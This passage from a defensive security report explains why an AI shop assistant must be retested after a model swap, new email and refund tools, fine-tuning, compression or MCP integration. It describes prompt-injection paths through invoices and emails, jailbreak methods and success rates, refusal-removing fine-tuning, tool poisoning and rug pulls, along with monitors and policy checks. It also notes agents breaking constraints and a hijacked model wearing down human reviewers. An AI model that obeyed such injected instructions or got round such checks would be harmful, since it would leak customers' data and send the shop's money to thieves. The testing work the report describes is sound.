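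Paths also differ in likelihood and harm. Anyone can email the mailbox, but an attacker who wants to use an invoice has to get a customer to upload it. A false ticket may only waste someone's time, while a refund costs the shop money. Under Manadhata and Wing's weights, the mailbox and the refund tool are a sensible place to start, because together they let an attacker do a lot of damage with little effort.

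Pairs also leave out chains of actions. Dehghantanha separates goals that give an attacker more leverage, such as gaining extra privileges, from the outcomes that do the harm. In the shop, an email could make the assistant look up a stranger's order and then send the address to the attacker. A tester who tried the two steps separately might pass both, since the look-up alone keeps the address inside the shop and the email alone contains nothing secret. Two actions allow 2 sequences of two different actions, and four allow 12, so the number of two-step chains rises from 2 × 2 = 4 to 3 × 12 = 36. Many of these are pointless, such as issuing a refund and then opening a ticket, but a tester has to go through them all to find the few that matter.

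### Two rules for dangerous combinations

Most developers won't list 36 chains, but they can use two rules of thumb from 2025 to identify the combinations most likely to cause trouble.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content to fetch the data and send it out. External communication includes less obvious routes than email, such as loading an image from the attacker's server or showing the user a link to click. A single tool can supply all three, as a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub did.

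Today, a malicious invoice can make the shop's assistant look up an order, but the result goes only to staff or to the customer in the chat, provided the chat window doesn't load images or show links. The email tool would complete the trifecta by giving the attacker who wrote the invoice a way to receive the data. A customer who attacks through the chat doesn't need the tool, because they already receive the assistant's replies.

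Willison is mainly concerned about people who combine tools from different suppliers. Suppliers had promptly fixed nearly all the data-theft flaws he lists in their own products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this for a combination they didn't build, such as a shop's own order look-up joined to somebody else's mailbox connector.

Refund fraud falls outside the trifecta because the attacker needs no private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties within one session:

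- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's example of an inbox assistant is close to the shop's plan. In that example, a spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can stop this by removing any one property. The assistant could accept email only from trusted senders (no A), have no access to private data (no B), or write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (no C).

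In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule and praised it for covering changes of state. Willison then added a correction, noting that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change state) as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. By that diagram, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and issues refunds would be safe unless its owner counted the payment system as sensitive under B.

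The Rule of Two is also less useful for comparing versions. The shop's assistant already has all three properties, since it reads uploads, looks up orders and opens tickets, and it will still have them after the changes. The rule therefore gives the same warning for both versions, even though the new one can send money to a thief.

Human approval also has weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a hijacked model that kept sending requests to a human reviewer, with no automatic limits. Even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through in 92.6% of cases, because each request had a small chance of being approved. The figure depends on assumptions about the reviewer, but persistence would help an attacker under most plausible assumptions.

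The rule applies to one session, and a developer may rely on a new session to clear hostile text. Turning on memory would remove the separation between sessions without changing the list of tools.

### The argument for testing after a change

The path count and the two rules help an owner decide where to look. They don't show that anyone needs to run a test. That takes an argument with three premises:

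1. A test result holds for the configuration that the testers attacked.
2. A significant change alters attack paths, success rates or consequences.
3. Nobody can reliably predict the effect from a description of the change.

If all three are true, an owner who makes a significant change has to test again or stop relying on the old result. By this argument, the owner can still accept an untested risk but can't present the old report as evidence about the new system.

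Test results can still apply after a change if the new configuration is similar to the one tested. If the shop replaces its model, the login page is as secure as it was before, and NIST lets assessors reuse results for controls that a change doesn't affect. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. But they also published 95 attacks that succeeded against the model Qwen and against none of the closed models.

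Test results from an old version of a system can still be useful for testing a new one. If an attack succeeded before, that is a good reason to try it again. An earlier failure is harder to rely on, because it may have depended on the component that changed. The owner can trace the code to show that a change doesn't affect the login page, but nobody can do this for an attack that goes through the model when the model itself has changed.

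The premise about significant changes is largely circular, because a significant change is by definition one likely to affect security. An owner who calls a change insignificant therefore has to explain why it leaves attack paths, success rates and consequences as they were. This is sometimes easy to do, as when the shop removes the refund tool and changes nothing else. It loses three attack paths and gains none, so it has little reason to look for new exposure.

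The claim about prediction is the most open to dispute, because descriptions do predict some effects. The owner could fill in the table of 12 paths without attacking anything. But descriptions are much less useful for predicting success rates. Aljumaily and colleagues ran the same 13 tasks on two small downloadable models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks per model for each defence. Without a defence, the smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 67% of attacks and the larger one in 86%. When they marked untrusted text so that the model could recognise it, and had the same model check that text for injections, the rates fell to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger one.

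The smaller model was therefore safer without the defence and less safe with it. An owner who knew only that the new model was larger could not have predicted either result. Both models are far weaker than current commercial ones and the attacks were fixed in advance, so the percentages don't apply to the shop. Still, the models' safety ranking depended on the rest of the system, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rank models by description.

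An audit of a tool's description similarly cannot list all the behaviour that the description produces in a model, because that behaviour varies with the user's request, the text the model has read and the results of earlier calls. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a way to restrict what tools can do, treats this behaviour as what matters for security.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Some designs avoid the need to predict the model's behaviour. They place the security decision in ordinary software that checks each action before it happens. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how one of them, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, works:

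1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request, but none of the untrusted content, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as an order number. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

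Suppose a shop employee asks such an assistant to answer the latest email. Hidden text in the email might change the order number that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a refund to the plan. A policy can also block any refund whose order number came from an email.

There is a serious objection to testing after a model swap. As *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) puts it, an attacker cannot "convince" a policy that sits outside the text the model reads. Aljumaily and colleagues go further by simulating a model that always obeys the attacker. If the policy's checks hold even then, the owner can predict that no replacement model will weaken the guarantee they provide.

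The objection is correct about actions that the policy forbids. If the shop's payment software sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, a hijacked assistant can't send the money to a stranger's card, whichever model the shop uses. But the policy still allows a refund to a customer who has kept the goods and emails a false story about returning them, and whether the story gets the customer a refund depends on the model.

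Tests on real models show the same pattern. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, the smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of cases and the larger model in 84%. Their strictest monitor, which limited each task to the actions it required, stopped most of these attempts, letting through 1.3% of attacks with the smaller model and 7.7% with the larger. All the successful attacks came from one task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, reports a similar gap. Its checks refused the payment in all 240 banking cases where a model tried to pay the attacker's account. In 2.8% of cases with one model and 7.9% with another, the attack still diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before.

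A guarantee also covers only the tools and rules that its developers wrote down, and changes to a system often affect both. Each tool in CaMeL has its own policy function (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*), so the shop would have to write two more, for email and refunds. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) acknowledges that an incomplete policy in its own design may allow behaviour that it should have excluded. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated incomplete policies by leaving out rules at random. With every rule in place, a fully hijacked model caused average harm of 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, the average rose to 1.62. They devised the scale and the simulated attacker themselves, but it is hard to dispute that missing rules increase harm.

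Even a complete set of rules for single tool calls can miss a bad sequence. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule such as "every ticket must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole plan before it runs. They tested it on seven unsafe plans they wrote for a security operations centre, including one that disconnected a computer without approval. The extension caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the test shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters.

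Developers can check some policy changes without attacking the system. *ActGov* (2026) describes a process that accepts an updated policy only after a formal proof that it preserves a set of fixed security rules. If the shop has such a rule about order data, it can add an email tool and know that the new policy still respects the rule. But the proof covers only rules that someone has written, and a new refund tool may need one about who deserves a refund.

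If a system with this kind of design gets a new model but keeps the same policy, tools and checking software, its owner can rely on the forbidden actions staying forbidden. The claim that nobody can predict the effect of a change is therefore too broad for such a system. After a model swap of this kind, the test can concentrate on harm that the policy allows. The shop is changing its tools as well as its model, so it would also need to test the new policies.

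The checking software needs testing too. Aljumaily and colleagues compared a simple version of a monitor with a more careful one that enforced the same kind of rule. The simple version would have allowed 18 of 33 working attack variants, many of them disguised values such as misleading web addresses, while the more careful one would have allowed 6. Their threat model assumes that no attacker can tamper with the monitor, the policy or the tools' own code. A penetration tester can't assume this, because an attacker who breaks into the server that stores the policy can rewrite the policy.

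## Changing the model

Suppose the shop postpones the mailbox and the two new tools and replaces only the model, leaving the system prompt, existing tools, filters and permissions unchanged. The assistant still has the four attack paths that the last penetration test covered, but attacks through any of them may succeed more often or less often than before.

### What differs when only the model changes

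AI companies train their models to follow users' instructions closely and to ignore instructions from anyone else. "Better instruction following" in a release note could refer to either kind of training, so the shop can't tell from the note whether the new model is more likely to obey instructions in a malicious invoice.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates in their competition with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

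Models also differ in what they refuse. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families with the same 726 adversarial prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often. Customers usually prefer fewer refusals, but if the shop's old model tended to refuse anything unusual, those refusals gave the shop some protection that nobody had designed or documented, and the new model may not provide it.

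A new model may accept new types of input. If the old model could read only text, the application had to extract the text from each uploaded invoice. If the new one accepts images and the application starts passing it the whole page, instructions inside a logo or photograph can reach the model, and a filter that checks only text won't catch them. In that case, the shop has unintentionally added an untrusted source by swapping the model.

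The system prompt is another problem, because the shop's staff wrote it by trial and error on the old model. They reworded the rule about showing customers only their own orders until the old model followed it. The new model may apply the same wording differently, for instance when a customer asks about an order their husband placed.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied failures of this general kind. They use the term *negative flips* for cases where the new version gets something wrong that the old version got right. They compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu then looked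 for a measurement to predict the failures, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, but none worked best for every task and every update. They studied accuracy, not security, but a new version can also break a system prompt rule that the old version obeyed.

### Jailbreak rates from one version to the next

In a recent study of three Anthropic models, a security result got worse after an update. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). The tests used 7,826 *harmful intents*, which are short descriptions of things a model should refuse to help with, such as fraud or malware.

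The tests used two kinds of automated jailbreak on all three models. In *tree search*, an uncensored attacker model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising ones, and rewrites them based on the target's replies. In *one-shot persuasion*, the attacker model rewrites the request once, for example as a question from a researcher, without feedback from the target. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

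| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack families | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

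Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was easier than either. The last three rows help explain why. Fable 5 gave no reply to almost half the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and only a little better on Fable 5.1. Persuasion worked far better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, whether or not the empty replies are counted.

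The update also improved some results. Under tree search, the attack success rate for child-safety intents fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. An owner who tested only that category would have concluded that the update made the model safer.

The main caveat is that Franco used a different attacker model in the last round. Qwen3-32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B attacked Fable 5.1. Both attacker models had their refusals removed. Fable 5.1 may therefore look weaker partly because it faced a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rate about equally for both attack families, whereas most of the rise was in persuasion. That argument isn't decisive, because a better writer might help most with one-shot persuasion, where the attacker gets no second try. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker model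 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so and makes a claim only about the direction of the change, not its size.

The study also measures jailbreaks, not prompt injection, so it doesn't show whether a model that has become easier to jailbreak is easier to hijack. Franco tested the models without an application around them, so the results don't reflect any protection from a system prompt or output filter.

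Google's open Gemma models followed a similar up-and-down pattern. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used a program that generates jailbreaks, alters and combines the best ones, and keeps the most successful of each kind. Harmful replies followed 21.3% of the resulting attacks on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images. Mitra suspects that adding image input disturbed the model's earlier safety training, but can't rule out other changes in how Google trained it. Mitra ran the program only three times per model, too few to show a statistically significant difference, although every run on Gemma 3 scored higher than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

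### Why old attacks understate the risk

Replaying the attacks that worked before is the easiest test after a model change. Gray Swan AI, the security company behind the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, has published the best evidence on how well this works for prompt injection.

In the competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models and also varied by the kind of agent. Attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, like the shop's assistant, compared with 3.1% against agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Even the most resistant model was successfully attacked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Gray Swan had asked companies to turn off any extra filters around their models, so the rates are for the models alone.

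After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two that had not been included, one of which was Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model.

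Some of the large apparent improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is probably real, but the comparison favours the newer model. The replay set includes attacks that participants found by working on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none found by working on Gemini 3 Pro. A fair comparison would give attackers the same amount of time with each model.

Whether an attack works on another model depends heavily on which model it was found on. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time when replayed on each of the other models. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same asymmetry in an earlier Gray Swan competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts.

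Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a deeper weakness in instruction following to succeed against a well-trained model, and that other models share this weakness. A simpler explanation is that people stop looking for attacks when they find one that works. On a weak model they stop at an easy trick, so they collect few of the difficult attacks that a stronger model would require. Participants could also reuse attacks from one model on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

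Now suppose the shop's assistant had run on Qwen3 VL, and the shop upgraded to Claude Opus 4.5. If the shop's regression suite resembled the Qwen attacks in the replay set, every attack in it would fail. Yet people who attacked Claude Opus 4.5 itself hijacked it in about a third of the scenarios. The upgrade would still be an improvement, but the shop would not know how much risk remained.

Mitra measured this difference directly, although for jailbreaks. Mitra replayed the attacks found on Gemma 3 against Gemma 4, and 2.4% of them drew a harmful reply. A new search on Gemma 4 reached 12.3%. An owner who only replayed the old attacks would have missed most of what an attacker could find with a new search.

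Replays are still useful because related models often share weaknesses. In the earlier Gray Swan competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar patterns of vulnerability. *REPRO* (2026), which describes another automated attack program, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 after small changes, though it doesn't measure how often. If a stored attack succeeds against the new model, the shop has found a real problem in a few minutes. Replays are more informative when an owner moves to a weaker model, perhaps to save money, because attacks that worked on a strong model tend to work on weaker ones.

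### Fine-tuning and compression

An owner can also keep the existing model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on chosen examples. The shop might use past support conversations, so that the assistant learns the right tone and the product names. Those examples would be harmless, but training on them could still make the model behave in harmful ways.

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. Each training example contains an innocent question, a helpful answer and a refusal, and the training teaches the model to prefer the answer. The data contains nothing harmful, so it passes a content check, but the fine-tuned model then complies with harmful requests. A business could create similar data simply to stop its assistant from refusing ordinary questions.

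Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety in some categories more than others, according to earlier work cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of code that models write. A fine-tuned model that still refuses to write malware may therefore have become more willing to help with fraud. Some agents update their own parameters, memory or tools as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing these agents once isn't enough, since each update can change how safe they are.

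*Quantization*, the most common way to compress a model, rounds each parameter so it can be stored in fewer bits. The model then needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware, but the rounding slightly changes its behaviour. According to *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for compressed models, safety suffers more than other abilities because recognising a harmful request depends on fine distinctions that rounding blurs.

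*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared the 16-bit version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with several compressed versions, using 300 prompts per test. The 16-bit version complied with 43% of requests to deceive somebody, and a 4-bit version complied with 54%. Compliance with more plainly harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but that difference is only 13 prompts and could be chance. The score for following clear, ordinary instructions barely changed, from 83% to 82%. A team that checked only whether the compressed model still followed ordinary instructions could easily have missed the increase in compliance with requests to deceive.

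Compression doesn't always weaken safety. In the same experiment, a compression method called AWQ reduced compliance with harmful requests to 11%. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and calls the evidence on compressing a finished model inconclusive, noting that moderate compression sometimes makes jailbreaks harder. Methods that simulate the rounding during training weaken safety more consistently. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) also tested pruning, which deletes parameters with small values, and found that the effect on safety did not grow smoothly with the share deleted. An owner who has tested a model with 10% of its parameters removed therefore can't assume much about its safety with 20% removed.

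An attacker can also look for inputs that work only on the compressed version. Agnihotri and colleagues used a program to search for a short string of text that would make the 4-bit model comply and the 16-bit model refuse. On 426 requests not used in the search, adding the string widened the gap in harmful compliance between the two models from 8 to 14 percentage points. The attack was weak, because most of this change came from the 16-bit model refusing more often. But if customers were using the 4-bit model, a tester using the 16-bit model would have seen the string make the model safer when it made the customers' version slightly less safe.

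Compression can also distort the measurement. On an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the 4-bit version appeared to comply with 78% of harmful requests, up from 57%, but the researchers classed 42% of its replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive. Testers need to read a sample of the replies before treating a higher compliance rate as a security problem.

### Filters that depend on the model

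The shop's filters stay the same when the model changes, but they may not work as well. Suppose its developers wrote the card-number filter to catch 16 digits in a row, because the old model always wrote card numbers that way. If the new model puts a space after every fourth digit, the filter lets the numbers through. The developers can fix this easily once they know about it.

Failures are harder to notice in filters that rely on the model's internal representation of a text. An *embedding* is a list of numbers a model uses to represent text. Some applications train a small *classifier* to sort embeddings into harmful and harmless, which takes less computation than having a second language model read everything. The classifier learns from one model version's embeddings, but the next version may represent the same text with different numbers.

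Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models. They then shifted the embeddings, mostly by adding random noise, without changing the classifiers. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

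The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of their mistakes had confidence above 0.8, so an owner who monitored confidence would probably have thought the filter was working. To notice the failure, the owner would have needed a set of labeled comments and a reason to rerun the filter on them.

The experiment did not use a real model update, and the shift it tested may have been larger than reported. Sahoo and colleagues say that noise of size 0.02 turns the embedding by about one degree. But their formula for random noise adds that amount to each of the roughly 900 numbers in an embedding, which would turn it by about 30 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but not that a minor update would cause this. A real update could shift the embeddings less, or much more if the new model has a different internal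 structure. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every model update, which is sensible because nobody knows the size of the shift in advance.

Filters that read plain text with their own model don't have this problem, since their embeddings stay the same. A business that rents its main model usually can't see that model's internal numbers, so the risk mostly affects companies that run their own models and AI companies.

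### Whether newer models are usually safer

An owner might object that all this testing is unnecessary, because AI companies work hard on security and new models are usually safer than the ones they replace. There is good evidence that newer models are usually safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer ones tended to commit fewer safety violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the replayed attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8.

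But a trend across 72 models is weak evidence about any one upgrade. A rank correlation of −0.61 means release date accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the ranking. Most upgrades are also between neighbouring versions, so the expected improvement is small and other differences can easily outweigh it.

Direct comparisons of neighbouring versions are more mixed:

- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. Five of the new models broke their constraints less often and four more often. The largest increases were 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT. No attacker was involved, so the results concern the agents' own behaviour.
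- In the tests by Ford and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models, and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The paper's percentages don't agree with one another, so only the direction of each overall change is worth using.
- *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found that the gap between code that works and code that is also secure widened in the middle versions of three model families, then narrowed again. This appeared when the researchers took 50 answers per task, but not when they took one. A comparison of the oldest and newest versions would have missed it.

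None of these comparisons measures indirect prompt injection in an application like the shop's or shows that newer models are generally less safe. An owner with no other information should probably expect the new model to be at least as hard to attack as the old one. That is a good reason to upgrade rather than stay on an old model just because somebody once tested it.

A general trend towards safer models is a weak reason to skip the test. The shop needs to know whether a stranger's invoice can make its assistant reveal an order, and a model can improve overall while becoming easier to trick in this way. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the success rate for cybercrime requests fell from 83% to 2%, but the rate for misinformation requests was still 53% with Gemma 4. Even if three upgrades in four made the shop's assistant safer, it would be careless not to spend a day or two checking whether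 this one did. The case for skipping the test is much stronger for an assistant that can only read public help articles.

### Tests for a model change

In the most useful comparison, the shop runs the old and new models side by side with the same system prompt, tools and filters, so that any difference in the results comes from the model. It has to do this before the AI company retires the old version. The shop also needs to record the exact model version and settings, because settings can affect security. In the Gray Swan replay, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with its reasoning step turned on and 35% with it turned off.

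Six tests cover the differences that a new model can bring:

1. **Replay the stored attacks on both models.** Testers should compare the results attack by attack as well as in total, because a better average can hide a new failure. They should count refusals, empty replies and harmful tool calls separately. Mitra found that counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success overstated harmful transfer between Gemma versions by 6 to 16 times.
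2. **Look for new attacks on the new model.** Testers should begin with the paths that could do the most harm, which for the shop means invoices that trigger an order look-up. They should revise each attack in response to what the new model does. Attacks that have worked on other strong models are a better starting point than those that worked only on the old one.
3. **Try every new type of input.** If the model now accepts images, testers should place instructions inside an image as well as in text. If the shop has no need for images, it can block them and check that the block works.
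4. **Test each security rule in the system prompt.** For the privacy rule, a tester might ask for a stranger's order directly, then as a relative of the customer, then through an uploaded file. The label that the shop added to stop forged approvals needs the same treatment, because it relies on the model copying text into the right field.
5. **Measure the filters on labelled examples.** Some of these should be outputs from the new model, since its style may differ. The shop should count what each filter misses and what it blocks by mistake, and ignore how confident the filter is. A classifier that reads the model's embeddings needs retraining before this test.
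6. **Attack the copy that customers will use.** If the shop has fine-tuned or compressed the model, a test of the original doesn't count. The same goes for a hosted model if the AI company offers several versions under similar names.

The shop will probably want to adjust the system prompt for the new model. It should do this after the side-by-side comparison and then repeat the tests that the new wording could affect. If it changes the prompt and the model at the same time, it won't be able to tell which one caused a new failure.

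The results may well be mixed. Suppose the new model resists attacks through the customer chat better than the old one, but obeys instructions hidden in uploaded files more often. The shop could switch models and turn off the order look-up whenever the assistant is reading an upload. It could also keep the old model for uploads and use the new one for everything else. Sheng and Lu tried a similar arrangement, only as a proof of concept, in which software sends the cases most likely to go wrong back to the old model. Turning off the look-up is simpler, because it works whichever model the shop uses and leaves only one model to test after the next change.

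## Adding tools and agent capabilities

A model without tools usually suggests a list of steps, which the user carries out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). This is slow, but the user can notice a strange step and stop. A model with tools carries out the steps itself, often before anyone has read them. Suppose the shop now keeps its current model and adds only the email and refund tools.

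A successful injection can then do harm that is hard to undo. Staff can delete a false ticket, but they can't recall an email, and a refund is hard to recover. One injection can also lead to several actions, because the model reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next. Qi and colleagues warn that a small error early in such a sequence can grow into a serious action later.

The new tools also give the assistant authority that its attackers lack. The assistant can take money out of the shop's account, which no customer can do, so a thief only has to persuade the assistant to transfer the money.

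### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem in a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics, but the same directory held the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

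The original confused deputy problem arose after a change to the compiler's permissions. Hardy argues that the code that wrote the output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its new permission. To foresee the problem, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The shop could repeat Tymshare's mistake if it builds its refund tool the way it built the order look-up, with an account that can refund any order. The tool takes an order number and an amount. If a customer types a stranger's order number, or an uploaded invoice contains one, the model may pass it to the tool, and the payment company then receives a valid request from the shop. The request doesn't show that the order number came from the customer or the invoice while the permission came from the shop.

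Hardy's solution is a *capability*, a reference that identifies something and carries permission to use it. A Tymshare user could have given the compiler a capability for their own output file, but not for the billing file, because they had no capability for that file. In the shop, the application could give the refund tool only references to the signed-in customer's orders. The model could choose among those orders but couldn't refer to anyone else's, even if an attacker persuaded it to try.

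This wouldn't stop false claims about returned goods, or an attacker who uses the customer's own permissions. Anthropic states that when someone connects its model Claude to an outside service, that person's permissions on the service determine what Claude can access. This rule prevents users from exceeding their own permissions through Claude. But a stranger who sends the user a malicious document may gain the use of all the user's permissions.

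### How Model Context Protocol tools work

The shop could write its own software for each tool or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. According to Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap*, developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026.

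An MCP *server* offers tools, and a *client* inside the AI application uses them. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, they work together as follows:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts.
3. The client passes these definitions to the model.
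4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the parameters. For an email tool, these might be the recipient, subject and message.
5. The client sends the call to the server, along with any credentials it requires. The server runs the tool and returns the result for the model to read.

The tool definition has no field for the credentials the tool uses. Someone who reviews only an email tool's definition can't tell whether the tool can only send from one address or can also open every staff mailbox.

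A tool's definition can include *annotations*, such as labels that mark the tool as read-only or destructive. A client might use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The maintainers' blog for the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes these labels as only hints, because the developer of a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

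### Four ways these tools add risk

*Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that prompt injection and confused deputies affected tool-using models before MCP existed. MCP makes it much easier to add tools written by strangers, who also write text that the model reads.

A developer can put hostile instructions in a tool's description, an attack known as *tool poisoning*. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) explains that attackers can use invisible characters to hide these instructions from human reviewers. The model may see the description whenever the tool is available, so the attack can work even if the model never calls the tool.

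Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for tool poisoning in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. A scanner searched the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns and found no openly hostile tool descriptions, from which Kraishan estimates that at most 0.027% of servers have them. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and applying the same formula to those repositories raises the limit to about 0.09%. The crude form of this attack seems to be rare in the registry, though the scanner could have missed disguised instructions.

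A developer can also change a tool after a customer has approved it. If the change is malicious, security researchers call it a *rug pull*. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, warns that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. The specification recommends that servers notify the *client* when their list of tools changes, but an operator planning a malicious change has no reason to send that notification.

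Two studies measured how often registry entries change, with results that look contradictory:

- Kraishan found that 51% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 41%, the change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.
- Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and three quarters of those observed often enough never changed at all.

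The difference comes mostly from which servers were counted and over how long. Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with a single version, which can't have changed between versions, and the records cover almost a year. About 21% of all servers in the registry changed, close to Bharti's 19% after 89 days. Most of the changes were probably harmless. Even among the 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name, which is what a takeover would look like, Kraishan expects most to be routine migrations.

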